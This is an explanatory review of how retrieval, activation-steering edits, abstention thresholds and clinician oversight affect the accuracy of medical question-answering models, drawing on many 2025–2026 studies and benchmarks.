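The researchers also told one small model, Qwen3-4B, to prioritize the new evidence. The share of answers that kept outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and the share that were clinically correct rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. But the share that fully incorporated the revision rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%. A preference for the old text therefore didn't cause most of the problem, so an edit that pushes the model toward the new passage might not solve it either.

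Current guidelines sometimes disagree. In *ARCagent*, Chen (2026) studied ME/CFS (chronic fatigue syndrome), for which the UK guideline rules out cognitive behavioural therapy as a primary treatment, while a German assessment reports a short-term benefit. Chen built a register of such disagreements. When a question touches on one, the system looks for both positions and tells the model to present each with its source.

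On 1,200 questions, an AI judge scored Grok-4.20's answers at 91.1% when the model worked alone, 89.3% with a simpler retrieval system and 95.3% with the full one. Three medical graduate students, who didn't know which system had written each answer, gave scores of 94.1%, 89.5% and 93.6%, in the same order. Both sets of scores suggest that the simpler retrieval system made the answers worse, but the full system scored higher than the model alone only with the AI judge.

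In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) tested how conflicting research abstracts affect answers to questions about 1,476 medicines. They gave five models the abstracts most similar to the question, the ones that contradicted one another most, or the ones that contradicted one another least. They measured how many words each answer shared with official Australian patient information, and report that contradictory abstracts lowered this overlap by 18.2% on average, but their published scores imply a drop of about 13%. About three quarters of that drop also appeared with the least contradictory abstracts, so most of it probably came from using less relevant text. Word overlap is also a poor measure of whether medical advice is correct.

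### Whether a citation supports the claim

A citation lets the reader check the answer, which an inference-time edit cannot do. *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes three checks: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it suits the patient and the decision. It reports that in SourceCheckup, an evaluation of medical citations, answers with working links were not always fully supported, even when the models used retrieval.

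Kim and colleagues found failures of the first two kinds. They report that 11.1% of GPT-4o's references and 34.5% of Llama's matched none of the retrieved passages. When they checked a sample of these unmatched references by hand, they could not confirm the existence of 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's.

A citation to a real source can be more misleading than an invented one. GPT-4o wrote that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that had used 400 mg. But the study measured how the body processes the drug and did not address which dose was safest. A clinician who glanced at the source would see the same number and might think it confirmed the claim.

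Primary care physicians interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* said that checking where the references came from made them feel more secure. That feeling is justified only if someone also checks that the source supports the claim.

Software can do part of the work of checking answers against sources. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a system that splits an answer into single claims and compares each with the source documents. Smaller models benefited most, which suits hospitals that run their own models. With larger models, asking the model to criticise and revise its own draft improved answers about as much as fact-checking did.

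A checker can also distort a claim when it rewrites it. Huang compares two programs that revised the same drafts using the same evidence from general sources. One raised a score for source support by 12.9 points but preserved the intended meaning of only 16.0% of the drafts. The other raised the score by 8.0 points and preserved the meaning of 90.0%. Developers should therefore examine what a checker removes or changes, as well as how many of the resulting claims have support.

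### Edits that make a model follow its passages

An inference-time edit might help when the right passage is in the prompt but the model still answers from memory. In *ContextFocus*, Anand, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) built such an edit from 1,501 general-knowledge questions. The edit's direction is the mean activation for prompts with an instruction, a passage and a question, minus the mean for prompts with only the question.

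The tests used passages with deliberately false facts, which made it easy to tell whether an answer came from the passage or the model's memory. Llama-3.1-8B followed the passage on 35.3% of simple questions without the edit and 70.9% with it. A prompt designed for the same purpose reached 70.4%, and the two together reached 77.5%. Adding the edit to the prompt helped more on questions that required combining several false facts, raising the rate from 30.0% to 48.6%. Applying the direction at double strength worked well, but stronger edits made the text repetitive.

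In these tests, an edit succeeds when it makes the model repeat something false. For example, when a passage gave Irish as the official language of France, the unedited model corrected the error, but the edited model repeated it.

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, found a direction that makes a model rely more on memory when added and more on the passage it is given when subtracted. They tested subtraction on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Scores for following deliberately false documents rose by 5 to 20 points. On a benchmark closer to real search, where passages can be long, outdated or only partly relevant, accuracy rose by just 1.1 to 2.5 points.

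The edit also introduced errors when there was no conflict to resolve. On questions that the model had always answered correctly without a conflicting passage, accuracy fell from 100% to between 85.5% and 91.7%, depending on the dataset.

Newer designs are meant to be more selective. *TASK Memory* argues against constantly pushing the model toward the prompt, because a stored note may be relevant to only some questions. Its method chooses whether to encourage or restrain the use of each note for each question. *SPARK* (2026) trains a control that adjusts how much the model's memory contributes at each layer, but leaves broader tests with noisy, real-world search results to future work.

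None of these studies used medical questions. The closest medical example is the edit by Tripathi and colleagues, which kept models' answers consistent with a patient's record when a user contradicted it. The record was always right in those tests, so they don't show how the edit would affect answers when a document is wrong or outdated.

No published study also seems to have compared an activation edit with retrieval on the same medical questions. The closest evidence comes from two separate studies of Llama-3.1-8B. Repaired retrieval gained 6.6 points on Kim and colleagues' benchmarks, while Liu's fixed-direction edits brought no significant gain on MedQA. The studies used different questions and prompts, so their results don't show which method works better.

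### The dose question with retrieval, an edit or both

A truthfulness edit without retrieval gives the clinician either 40 mg or a more hesitant answer. Adding retrieval makes the result depend mainly on what the search returns.

| Search result | Retrieval alone | Retrieval plus an edit toward the passages |
|---|---|---|
| New guideline | Usually 20 mg, sometimes 40 mg from memory | 20 mg more often |
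| Old guideline | 40 mg, with a real citation | 40 mg, with the same citation |
| Both guidelines | 20 mg, 40 mg or a mixture | Still uncertain, since both figures are in the passages |
| Nothing relevant | 40 mg from memory, unless the system declines | 40 mg, or a figure from an unrelated passage |

An outdated guideline is the most dangerous result to retrieve, because the answer is faithful to a genuine source and matches what the model learned in training. Comparing the claim with its citation would not catch the error, so the developer has to prevent it earlier by removing superseded guidelines from the collection or marking them as out of date.

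The edit can even make a newer model's answers worse. If its training data included the 20 mg limit but the search returns the old guideline, the unedited model might reject the passage, but the edit makes the model more likely to write 40 mg.

Whether the edit helps overall depends on which of these conflicts is more common. Let A be the number of questions where the passage is right and the model's memory is wrong, and B the number where the reverse is true. If the edit raises the rate at which the model follows its passages by d, the net change in correct answers is:

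net change = d × (A − B)

Suppose that out of 1,000 questions, A is 60 and B is 40, and the edit raises the rate from 70% to 90%. The edit then corrects 12 answers and disrupts 8, for a net gain of 4. If better upkeep of the collection changes A to 90 and B to 10, the same edit corrects 18 and disrupts 2. These figures hold if the edit works equally well on both kinds of conflict and leaves the other 900 answers alone. If it disrupted 1% of those, up to 9 more correct answers would be lost, which would more than cancel the net gain of 4 in the first case.

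Cleaning up the collection would help even without the edit. At the original rate of 70%, the model gets 54 of the 100 conflicting questions right with the first collection and 66 with the second. Those 12 additional correct answers are three times as many as the edit adds with the first collection.

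## Withholding uncertain answers and sending them to a clinician

When a search for the dose limit finds nothing relevant, a system may still answer 40 mg from memory. It could instead withhold the answer and send the question to a clinician, which researchers call abstention. Some edits, such as LITO, include an option to decline, but a system can also abstain without any edit, as long as it can estimate which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

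### Coverage, errors and the threshold

A system that abstains gives each draft answer a confidence score and delivers the answer only if the score reaches a threshold. Two numbers describe the result:

coverage = answers delivered / questions asked

error rate among answered questions = wrong answers delivered / answers delivered

Raising the score threshold for delivering an answer lowers coverage, but it lowers the error rate among delivered answers only if wrong answers tend to score lower than right ones. Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong. If the score separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, the system could withhold those 200 and deliver the other 800. If the scores were random, about a fifth of the delivered answers would still be wrong even after the system withheld half of them.

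### Where the confidence score comes from

In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu compared several scores for Llama-3.1-8B on MedQA exam questions using AUROC, which measures how well each score ranks right answers above wrong ones.

| Source of the score | AUROC | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Simple uncertainty measures from one answer | 0.569 at best | Almost none |
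| Probe on the activations | 0.610 | Almost none, but requires access to the model's internals |
| Confidence the model states | 0.635 | A changed prompt, which lowered accuracy by 5.7 points |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.804 | Ten times the computation |

**Token probabilities** require the least extra computation, because the model already calculates them, but how well they detect wrong answers depends on the model. Vankadaru and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.764 for Llama-3.1, 0.497 for Meditron and 0.266 for PMC-LLaMA. A value so far below 0.5 means PMC-LLaMA usually gave its wrong answers higher probabilities than its right ones. A developer could reverse the score, but would first need graded answers to discover the problem.

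Agreement between repeated answers exposes errors that vary from one attempt to the next, but not errors the model makes every time. A model that learned the old dose limit may write 40 mg in all ten answers, and Huang notes that such agreement is not independent evidence. The 0.804 also seems to come from the training questions, where the probe scored 0.716, so the gap between the two methods may be smaller than it appears in the table.

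Any model that accepts text can be asked to state its confidence. In Liu's test, however, asking for a percentage changed the answers, and accuracy fell from 68.9% to 63.2%.

An activation probe reads the finished answer without changing it. The accuracy of Liu's probe fell from 0.716 on the training questions to 0.610 on the test questions (95% interval 0.577 to 0.642). Liu attributes most of the drop to sampling settings, which were more random for the training answers than for the test answers. A hospital that changes such a setting could therefore make the probe less accurate without changing the model or the probe itself.

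### What a weak probe achieves

Llama answered 66.8% of the 1,273 test questions correctly. Withholding the 40% of answers with the lowest probe scores raised accuracy among the rest to 72.3%. The counts below are calculated from Liu's percentages, and the row for random withholding shows the result expected from a score unrelated to correctness.

| Policy | Right answers delivered | Wrong answers delivered | Right answers withheld |
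|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 850 | 423 | 0 |
| Withhold 30%, chosen by the probe | 646 | 245 | 204 |
| Withhold 40%, chosen by the probe | 552 | 212 | 298 |
| Withhold 40% at random | 510 | 254 | 340 |
| Majority vote over ten answers | 925 | 348 | 0 |

The probe halves the number of wrong answers delivered, but most of that reduction comes from answering fewer questions. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have cut wrong answers from 423 to 254, and the probe removes only 42 more. Of the 509 answers it withholds, 298 are right.

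Lowering coverage from 70% to 60% did not improve accuracy. The additional 127 answers the system withheld were correct about 74% of the time, slightly more often than the answers it still delivered.

Of the 509 least trusted answers, 298 are right and 211 are wrong, so withholding them helps only if a wrong answer does more than 1.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good. But if it does more than 2.6 times as much harm, the delivered answers (552 right and 212 wrong) also do more harm than good, and the hospital would be better off without the tool. The harm probably exceeds that ratio for many clinical questions. A probe this weak is therefore useful only for a narrow range of questions, and Liu writes that it is not sufficient as a standalone clinical safeguard.

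Taking the majority vote of ten answers raised accuracy to 72.7%, 7.4 points above single answers generated with the same settings. Voting gives far more right answers than withholding, but also 136 more wrong ones, and takes ten times the computation. It corrected every overthinking error, since the model usually gets those questions right, but only 18.6% of the other errors.

Voting over fewer answers achieves part of the gain. A vote over three answers reached 69.2%, and a vote over five reached 71.8%. Using the probe to pick the best of three answers reached 70.6%, though the difference from the three-answer vote could be due to chance. A system that already generates several answers could also withhold its response when they disagree.

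### How many warnings are right

Vankadaru and colleagues report that when their probe was set to catch 90% of Llama-3.1's wrong answers, only 41% of the answers it flagged were wrong. That share rose to 58% when the probe was set to catch half of the wrong answers.

Llama got 20.8% of the questions wrong. Out of 1,000 answers, the stricter setting would flag about 452, of which 187 would be wrong and 265 right. The system would deliver the other 548, of which 21 would be wrong, an error rate of about 4%. That is a large improvement, but clinicians would have to handle nearly half of the questions.

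Meditron had a higher share of correct warnings, 74% at the same setting, but it got 56% of all questions wrong, so even random warnings would be right more than half the time. If the system withheld the flagged answers, about 17% of the delivered ones would still be wrong. A developer comparing detectors should therefore look at the remaining error rate as well as the share of correct warnings.

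Much of this result may also come from Meditron's probe detecting exam questions, on which the model makes most of its errors. Based on the published counts, a rule that flagged every exam question would catch 95% of Meditron's errors, and 73% of its warnings would be correct. For Llama, only 27% of the rule's warnings would be correct, so Llama's probe does detect more than whether a question comes from an exam.

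The probes often failed on new kinds of question. The team trained each probe on one question set and tested it on the other three. In 24 of the 48 combinations across the four models, the AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.55, close to guessing. Llama's probes did better. One trained on MedQA scored 0.821 on MedMCQA, another exam, but 0.608 on research questions from PubMedQA. A probe trained on the expert-labelled PubMedQA questions scored 0.543 on MedQA. A hospital can't assume that a probe trained on exam questions will work on the questions its clinicians ask.

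### What conformal methods guarantee

A developer who picks a threshold by trial and error has no assurance about future errors. Conformal methods set the threshold from a sample of graded questions, called the calibration set, in a way that provides a statistical guarantee. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, applied them to multiple-choice medical questions. The developer chooses a tolerated miss rate α, such as 10%, and then proceeds as follows:

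1. Run the model on the calibration questions and record the probability it gives to each option. The team used 30% of each dataset for this.
2. For each question, compute 1 minus the probability of the right option.
3. Find the value q that 90% of these scores do not exceed, with a small upward correction for the size of the sample.
4. For a new question, keep every option for which 1 minus its probability is at most q.

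The kept options form a set C(x) for question x. If y is the right answer, the guarantee is:

P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α

The system can answer when the set contains exactly one option and withhold the answer otherwise. Suppose q is 0.85, so the system keeps any option with a probability of at least 0.15. For one dose question, the model gives 40 mg a probability of 0.70 and 20 mg a probability of 0.20. Both stay in the set, so the system sends the question to a clinician. For another question, one option has a probability of 0.93, so the system delivers it.

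The guarantee covers all questions together, including those whose answers the system withholds. With α at 10%, the set may leave out the right answer for 100 of 1,000 questions. If the system answers 600 of the 1,000 and all 100 misses are among those 600, one in six of the answers it gives is wrong.

The average can also hide a group of patients for whom the method works badly. The right answer might be in the set for 95% of 800 ordinary questions but only 70% of 200 questions about kidney disease, and the overall rate would still be 90%.

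The guarantee assumes, above all, that new questions resemble the calibration questions, as if both were drawn at random from the same pool. A new guideline breaks this assumption. If the dose limit falls from 40 mg to 20 mg after calibration, a model trained on the old guideline may still give 40 mg a probability of 0.93. The prediction set then contains only 40 mg, so the system gives a wrong answer without warning. Moving the tool from a cancer clinic to a general practice, or from clinicians to patients, can have a similar effect. The developer then needs calibration questions from the new setting, and someone who knows the current guidance has to grade them.

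Free-text answers have no fixed list of options, so the methods need adapting. Huang describes one method that samples several answers and abstains when they differ too much, and another that scores each claim in a draft and removes the doubtful ones or makes them more general. The second method can meet its guarantee with an answer too vague to be useful.

### Whether models decline when information is missing

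A model can also abstain on its own by replying that it doesn't have enough information. Machcha and colleagues tested this by removing key details from exam questions and adding an option to abstain. Human annotators judged that abstaining was right in 77.6% of the cases they reviewed, but the model abstained in only 13.2% of those. When it did abstain, the annotators agreed 71.4% of the time. The team concludes that the model rarely abstains without good reason. But abstaining at random would have been right about 77.6% of the time, so the model chose its cases no better than chance. The percentages are also consistent with a sample of only 49 cases and seven abstentions, which would be too few to show whether the model abstains for good reason.

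More reasoning did not help. Turning on the "thinking" mode of the Qwen models made them slightly less likely to abstain.

Patient records present a similar problem. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) asked four models 1,500 questions about facts that the record did not contain. The models answered anyway in 9–30% of cases when the prompt included the full record, and in 1–12% when it included only the last visit. About half of these unwarranted answers contained invented values. A longer record probably gives a model more material for a plausible guess. A tool like ChatEHR might therefore invent less if clinicians selected a narrow time range, though it would also miss facts from earlier visits.

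Small changes in the wording of the option to abstain can also affect how often a model abstains. *CLEAR* (2026) removed the correct diagnosis from the list of options and found that GPT-5.2 abstained in over half of cases under one wording, but in only 25% when the option read "I don't know".

#### The cost of declining too often

Doctors can sometimes make a decision when information is missing. For example, they use the CHADS₂ score to estimate stroke risk in patients with an irregular heartbeat. A previous stroke counts for two points, which already means high risk, so a doctor can classify such a patient without knowing whether the patient has diabetes. If the only known risk factor is high blood pressure, which counts for one point, the classification depends on the missing facts.

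Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *ClinDet-Bench*, tested eight models on cases of both kinds from 16 scoring systems, including only systems the model could explain correctly. With complete information, the models were right at least 93% of the time. When the missing facts mattered and the prompt was plain, their answers pointed this out in only 11–64% of cases. In most of the errors the team analysed, the model had filled in a plausible value for the missing item.

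A prompt that asked for reasoning and encouraged caution raised the range to 43–86%. For Llama 4 Maverick, it also lowered accuracy on cases the model could have decided, from 81% to 62%. Watanabe and colleagues point out that needless abstention can delay treatment and lead to unnecessary tests. Their results are more encouraging than their conclusion that reducing premature answers inevitably increases needless abstention. Six of the eight models lost no accuracy on decidable cases when the cautious prompt replaced the plain one. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, stayed at 100% on these cases and improved from 43% to 67% on the others.

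A system that lacks information can often ask for it instead of passing the whole question to a clinician. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) let three models choose between deciding, asking and deferring in 200 simulated cases. The models' choices differed in 137 of them. Obtaining a relevant fact more clearly affected whether Qwen committed to a diagnosis than whether the diagnosis was correct. Developers who add an option to ask should therefore check that it improves the answers, since it may only make the model answer more often.

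#### Who judges the abstention

In open conversation, someone has to judge whether a reply was cautious enough. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and collected replies from four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In a sample of 50 replies, AI judges approved of how 66–84% handled the missing information, while two independent clinicians approved of 52% and 70%.

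The AI judges were clearly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but the two clinicians also differed by 18 points. Part of the disagreement may come from the test, because 14 of the 33 different prompts in the sample could still be answered after the deletion. A developer should agree with several clinicians on what counts as adequate abstention before they grade it.

### Whether a clinician catches the remaining errors

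Any realistic threshold lets some wrong answers through, and developers often count on the clinician to notice them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, tested how well this works.

The trial ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half received the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group each participant was in graded the diagnostic reasoning.

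| Outcome | Unchanged advice | Advice with errors | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases with no inserted errors. If those cases were unaffected, the reasoning score fell by about 28 points in the other three. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted the model, so the effect on those who read the false advice may be larger. The trained physicians in the trial were free to ignore the model but still missed many of its errors. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

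Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system.

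Citing sources can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone and then again after seeing an AI answer with citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers, but they also abandoned 23 right ones.

In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The citations may not have caused the whole difference, because a physician already persuaded by the AI's reasoning might also rate its sources more generously. The result is still a concern for retrieval systems, where a passage from an outdated guideline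 can appear to support the wrong dose.

*First, do NOHARM* (2025) notes that accurate systems can make people more likely to accept the errors that remain. Abstention could make this problem worse, because a tool that withholds its weakest answers will seem more reliable, and its users may check the answers it does give less carefully.

If the system sends a clinician its doubtful draft along with the question, the clinician may adopt the error that the threshold was meant to stop. Chanda and colleagues had physicians record their own answer before they saw the AI's, and a hospital could do the same. The hospital would also need enough clinicians to answer these questions. At the setting that catches 90% of Llama's errors, they would receive about 450 of every 1,000 questions, and more than half of the withheld drafts would have been right.

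### Using the same signal to warn or to correct

Liu used the same model's activations both to edit answers and to decide which ones to withhold. On the MedQA test, applying an edit matched to each kind of error barely changed the number of wrong answers delivered, while withholding 40% of the answers reduced it by 211.

Unlike an edit, a warning can rely on a pattern that correlates with errors without causing them. The system can also issue a warning after the answer is complete, when the signal is stronger but an edit can no longer change the text. Liu's probe for overthinking had a balanced accuracy (50% is guessing) of 54.4% just before the answer began and 62.3% at its end.

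A weak signal is safer to use for withholding answers than for editing them, provided someone is available to answer the withheld questions. If a warning is wrong, the clinician has to find a right answer elsewhere, but a wrong edit gives the clinician a false statement that the unedited model would not have made.

Using the same signal to edit answers and to decide when to withhold them could disable the warning. Liu's neural-network edit moved overthinking activations about halfway toward the average for correct answers but improved accuracy only slightly. A probe that reads those activations could now classify many answers that are still wrong as correct. Developers combining an edit with abstention should retrain and retest the probe on the edited model, or base the warning on another signal, such as a check of the answer against its source.

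## How to test an edit before clinical use

Published medical studies have produced conflicting results on whether edits correct more answers than they disrupt. A developer therefore has to test the exact edit with the model, retrieval and abstention that the finished tool will use. The order of the steps matters because choices made after seeing the test results can make an edit look better than it is.

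### Before the final test

The developer starts by writing down who will use the tool, what they will ask and which error would hurt a patient. A hospital might write that pharmacists will ask about drug interactions and that the harmful error is calling a dangerous combination safe. The hospital should also list the opposite error, warning against a harmless combination, because an edit may reduce one error while increasing the other.

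The same document should state how large a gain would justify the edit and how large a loss would rule it out. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu decided in advance to treat accuracy changes of less than 2.5 points as equivalent to no change, because 2.5 was half of the 5 points Liu took as the smallest clinically important difference. That margin suits an exam, but a tool that answers 100,000 questions a year could give nearly 2,500 more wrong answers and stay within it.

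Next, the developer divides the questions into separate sets for computing the direction, choosing the settings and running the final test. Questions about the same patient, or written from the same template, belong in the same set. Otherwise the edit may score well on the final test because the developer built it using near-copies of the test questions.

The developer then fixes the model version, direction, layers, strength, gate, prompt and sampling settings. Even the sampling settings can change the result. In Liu's main test, which used little randomness, steering had almost no effect, but in a test on 300 questions with more randomness, scores fell by 6.7 points with steering.

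Trying many versions on the final questions defeats the purpose of holding them back. If a developer tested 29 useless edits with independent results, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one showed a statistically significant gain.

### What to run beside the edit

The edited and unedited models should answer the same unseen questions with the same settings. Several other versions help to explain any difference between them:

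| Version to run | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Unedited model, run twice | How many answers change by chance |
| Edit code at zero strength | Whether the code alters answers by itself |
| Random directions at the same strength | Whether any disturbance would work as well |
| Direction from unrelated "yes" and "no" replies | Whether the edit only favours one answer |
| Best available prompt, with and without the edit | Whether the edit adds anything to a cheaper fix |
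| Retrieval, or withholding the least certain answers | Whether another safeguard prevents more harm |

The developer needs to test random directions at every strength they might use. Basu and colleagues, in *Interpretability without actionability*, got their best result at strength 10 but had no random-direction control at that strength.

The prompt that the edit is compared with also has to be good. When Liu told the model to criticise and revise its own reasoning, the model corrected 133 wrong answers but changed 208 right answers to wrong ones, and accuracy fell by 5.9 points. Even an edit that did nothing would look helpful compared with that prompt. The developer should use the same questions to choose both the prompt and the edit's strength.

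If the edit has no effect, the developer should also check that it is being applied to the model, for example by steering a behaviour known to respond to steering, as Liu did with refusals.

### When an edit does more harm than good

Corrections and disruptions need separate counts because their balance depends on how good the system already is. Let s be the share of hazards that the unedited system catches, c the share of misses that the edit corrects, and d the share of correct detections that it disrupts. Then:

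net change per hazard = c(1 − s) − d·s

The edit breaks even, correcting as many misses as it disrupts detections, when s = c / (c + d). Here s is the share of hazards the model detects without the edit, c is the share of misses the edit corrects, and d is the share of detections it disrupts. Basu and colleagues' best edit corrected 19 of 79 misses (24%) and disrupted 4 of 65 detections (6%), so it breaks even when s is about 80%. The table applies these rates to 100 hazards.

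| Hazards caught without the edit | Misses corrected | Detections disrupted | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 13.2 | 2.8 | +10.5 |
| 73 | 6.5 | 4.5 | +2.0 |
| 80 | 4.8 | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| 90 | 2.4 | 5.5 | −3.1 |

The unedited model caught 45% of hazards by the original keyword search and 73% by the refined one. The same edit could therefore add 10 detections per 100 hazards or only 2, depending on which search the researchers use to score the replies. The rates themselves are also uncertain, and combining the ends of their 95% intervals gives a break-even point anywhere from 52% to 93%. In a better system, the rates might be even less favourable, since the remaining misses would probably be harder to correct.

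Counting every change equally can hide serious harm. Suppose an edit corrects 20 minor errors, such as a missing side effect, but introduces 3 that could kill a patient. The raw count is a net gain of 17. If clinicians had decided beforehand that a potentially fatal error counts as much as 10 minor ones, the weighted result would be a net loss of 10.

The formula also leaves out false alarms. Suppose the triage edit raised the false-alarm rate by 5 percentage points, an illustrative figure because the paper doesn't report the real one. On the study's 400 messages, of which 144 were hazardous, the edit would add about 13 false alarms and 15 detections. But only 6% of the real patient messages in the study contained a hazard. Among 1,000 messages like those, the edit would add about 47 false alarms and 6 detections. A test set with an unusually high share of hazards makes false alarms look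 rarer than they will be in a clinic.

### Whether the difference could be chance

When two versions of a model answer the same questions, McNemar's test uses only the questions that one version got right and the other got wrong. With b corrections and k disruptions, the test statistic is:

χ² = (|b − k| − 1)² / (b + k)

When Liu removed the overthinking direction from the model's activations, 131 wrong answers became right and 177 right answers became wrong. McNemar's test with continuity correction gives a statistic of 45² / 308, or about 6.6. If the removal were equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 100 tests (p ≈ 0.01). Treating the two runs as unrelated samples would give a p-value of about 0.06 for the same 3.6-point loss.

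Detecting a small gain in accuracy requires a large test set. If an edit changes whether 20% of answers are right, a developer needs about 3,900 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true net gain of 2 percentage points. The MedQA test set has 1,273 questions, which is too few to detect that gain reliably.

A low p-value doesn't make up for a flawed design. Basu and colleagues reported 19 corrections and 4 disruptions, which give an exact p-value of about 0.003, but they tested the direction on the same cases they used to derive it.

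### Rare but serious errors

An edit might cause a dangerous error so rarely that none appears in a test. Suppose clinicians review 3,000 edited answers and find no serious errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.001, so the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. When clinicians find no errors in a large number of answers n, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n.

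A service that gives 10,000 answers a day could have a serious error rate just under 1 in 1,000 and still make nearly 10 serious errors daily. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 reviewed answers with no serious errors. If reviewers miss half of the serious errors, finding none in 3,000 answers shows only that the rate is below about 1 in 500.

Finding rare harms with random questions takes a lot of questions. A developer can add a separate set of dangerous cases, such as fatal drug combinations and overdoses in children, to check whether the edit disrupts any of the answers. This set can reveal a problem but not how often it would occur in ordinary use.

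### What exam scores leave out

MedQA questions include all the relevant facts and a short list of answers, one of which is right. A clinician's question may omit the patient's kidney function, have several acceptable answers or depend on this year's guideline. MedQA gives no credit for asking a question or citing a source.

With OpenEvidence at 100%, MedQA is now useful mainly as an early check on small open models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, from September 2026, has no MedQA score in its table of science and health results. It uses HealthBench Professional, a test of free-text answers for clinicians:

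| Model | HealthBench Professional, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1% |

Physicians write the scoring criteria for each conversation. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, these cover accuracy, safety, communication, awareness of context, completeness and when to send the patient for more urgent care. The score includes a penalty for long answers. OpenAI created the benchmark, ran the tests on Claude models itself and used its own GPT-5.4 to apply the criteria, so small differences between companies' scores deserve some caution.

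Older free-text tests also still distinguish between models. LLM Reference lists a score of 33.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Hard, a difficult part of the original 2025 benchmark.

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 alone and 59.0 inside OpenAI's workspace for clinicians. An 11-point difference with the same model is a good reason to test an edit inside the complete tool. Physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7, which suggests that the criteria reward both sound medical judgment and thorough writing, which a busy doctor may not attempt.

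Giving a single answer is still easier than managing a patient. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 333 tasks in which a model has to question a virtual patient and use clinical tools. The best of 31 models succeeded on fewer than 30% of the tasks, although diagnostic accuracy reached 90.7%. Some models diagnosed well from a complete chart but much worse in conversation. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* (UCSF CODEX) describes a study in which a model gave accurate triage advice on its own but did far worse when human users supplied the information, partly because they left things out or misread the replies.

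### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

A 2026 disagreement about emergency advice shows how much the answer format can change a measured error rate. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 16 versions of each of 60 written cases. The tool had to choose one of four letters, which stood for monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24–48 hours, or going to the emergency department now.

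The tool was widely reported to have under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. That figure comes from 64 answers about two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The tool recommended too low a level of care in 33 of them, 28 of which were about asthma. In a separate set of 128 answers about stroke, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and a torn aorta, it made no such errors.

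The prompt required the tool to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first. OpenAI told Pulse that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six other models one version of each of the 60 cases, in four formats. A physician checked that the rewrites in a patient's own words kept the medical facts and the urgency.

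| Case wording | Answer format | Accuracy on all 60 cases | Under-triage on the 4 emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's own words | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's own words | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy varied by less than 6 points, but the highest figure for under-triage of emergencies was three times the lowest. All the free-text answers that counted as under-triage fell in the 24–48 hour category. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. Two AI judges had to reduce that advice to one letter and scored only its main recommendation.

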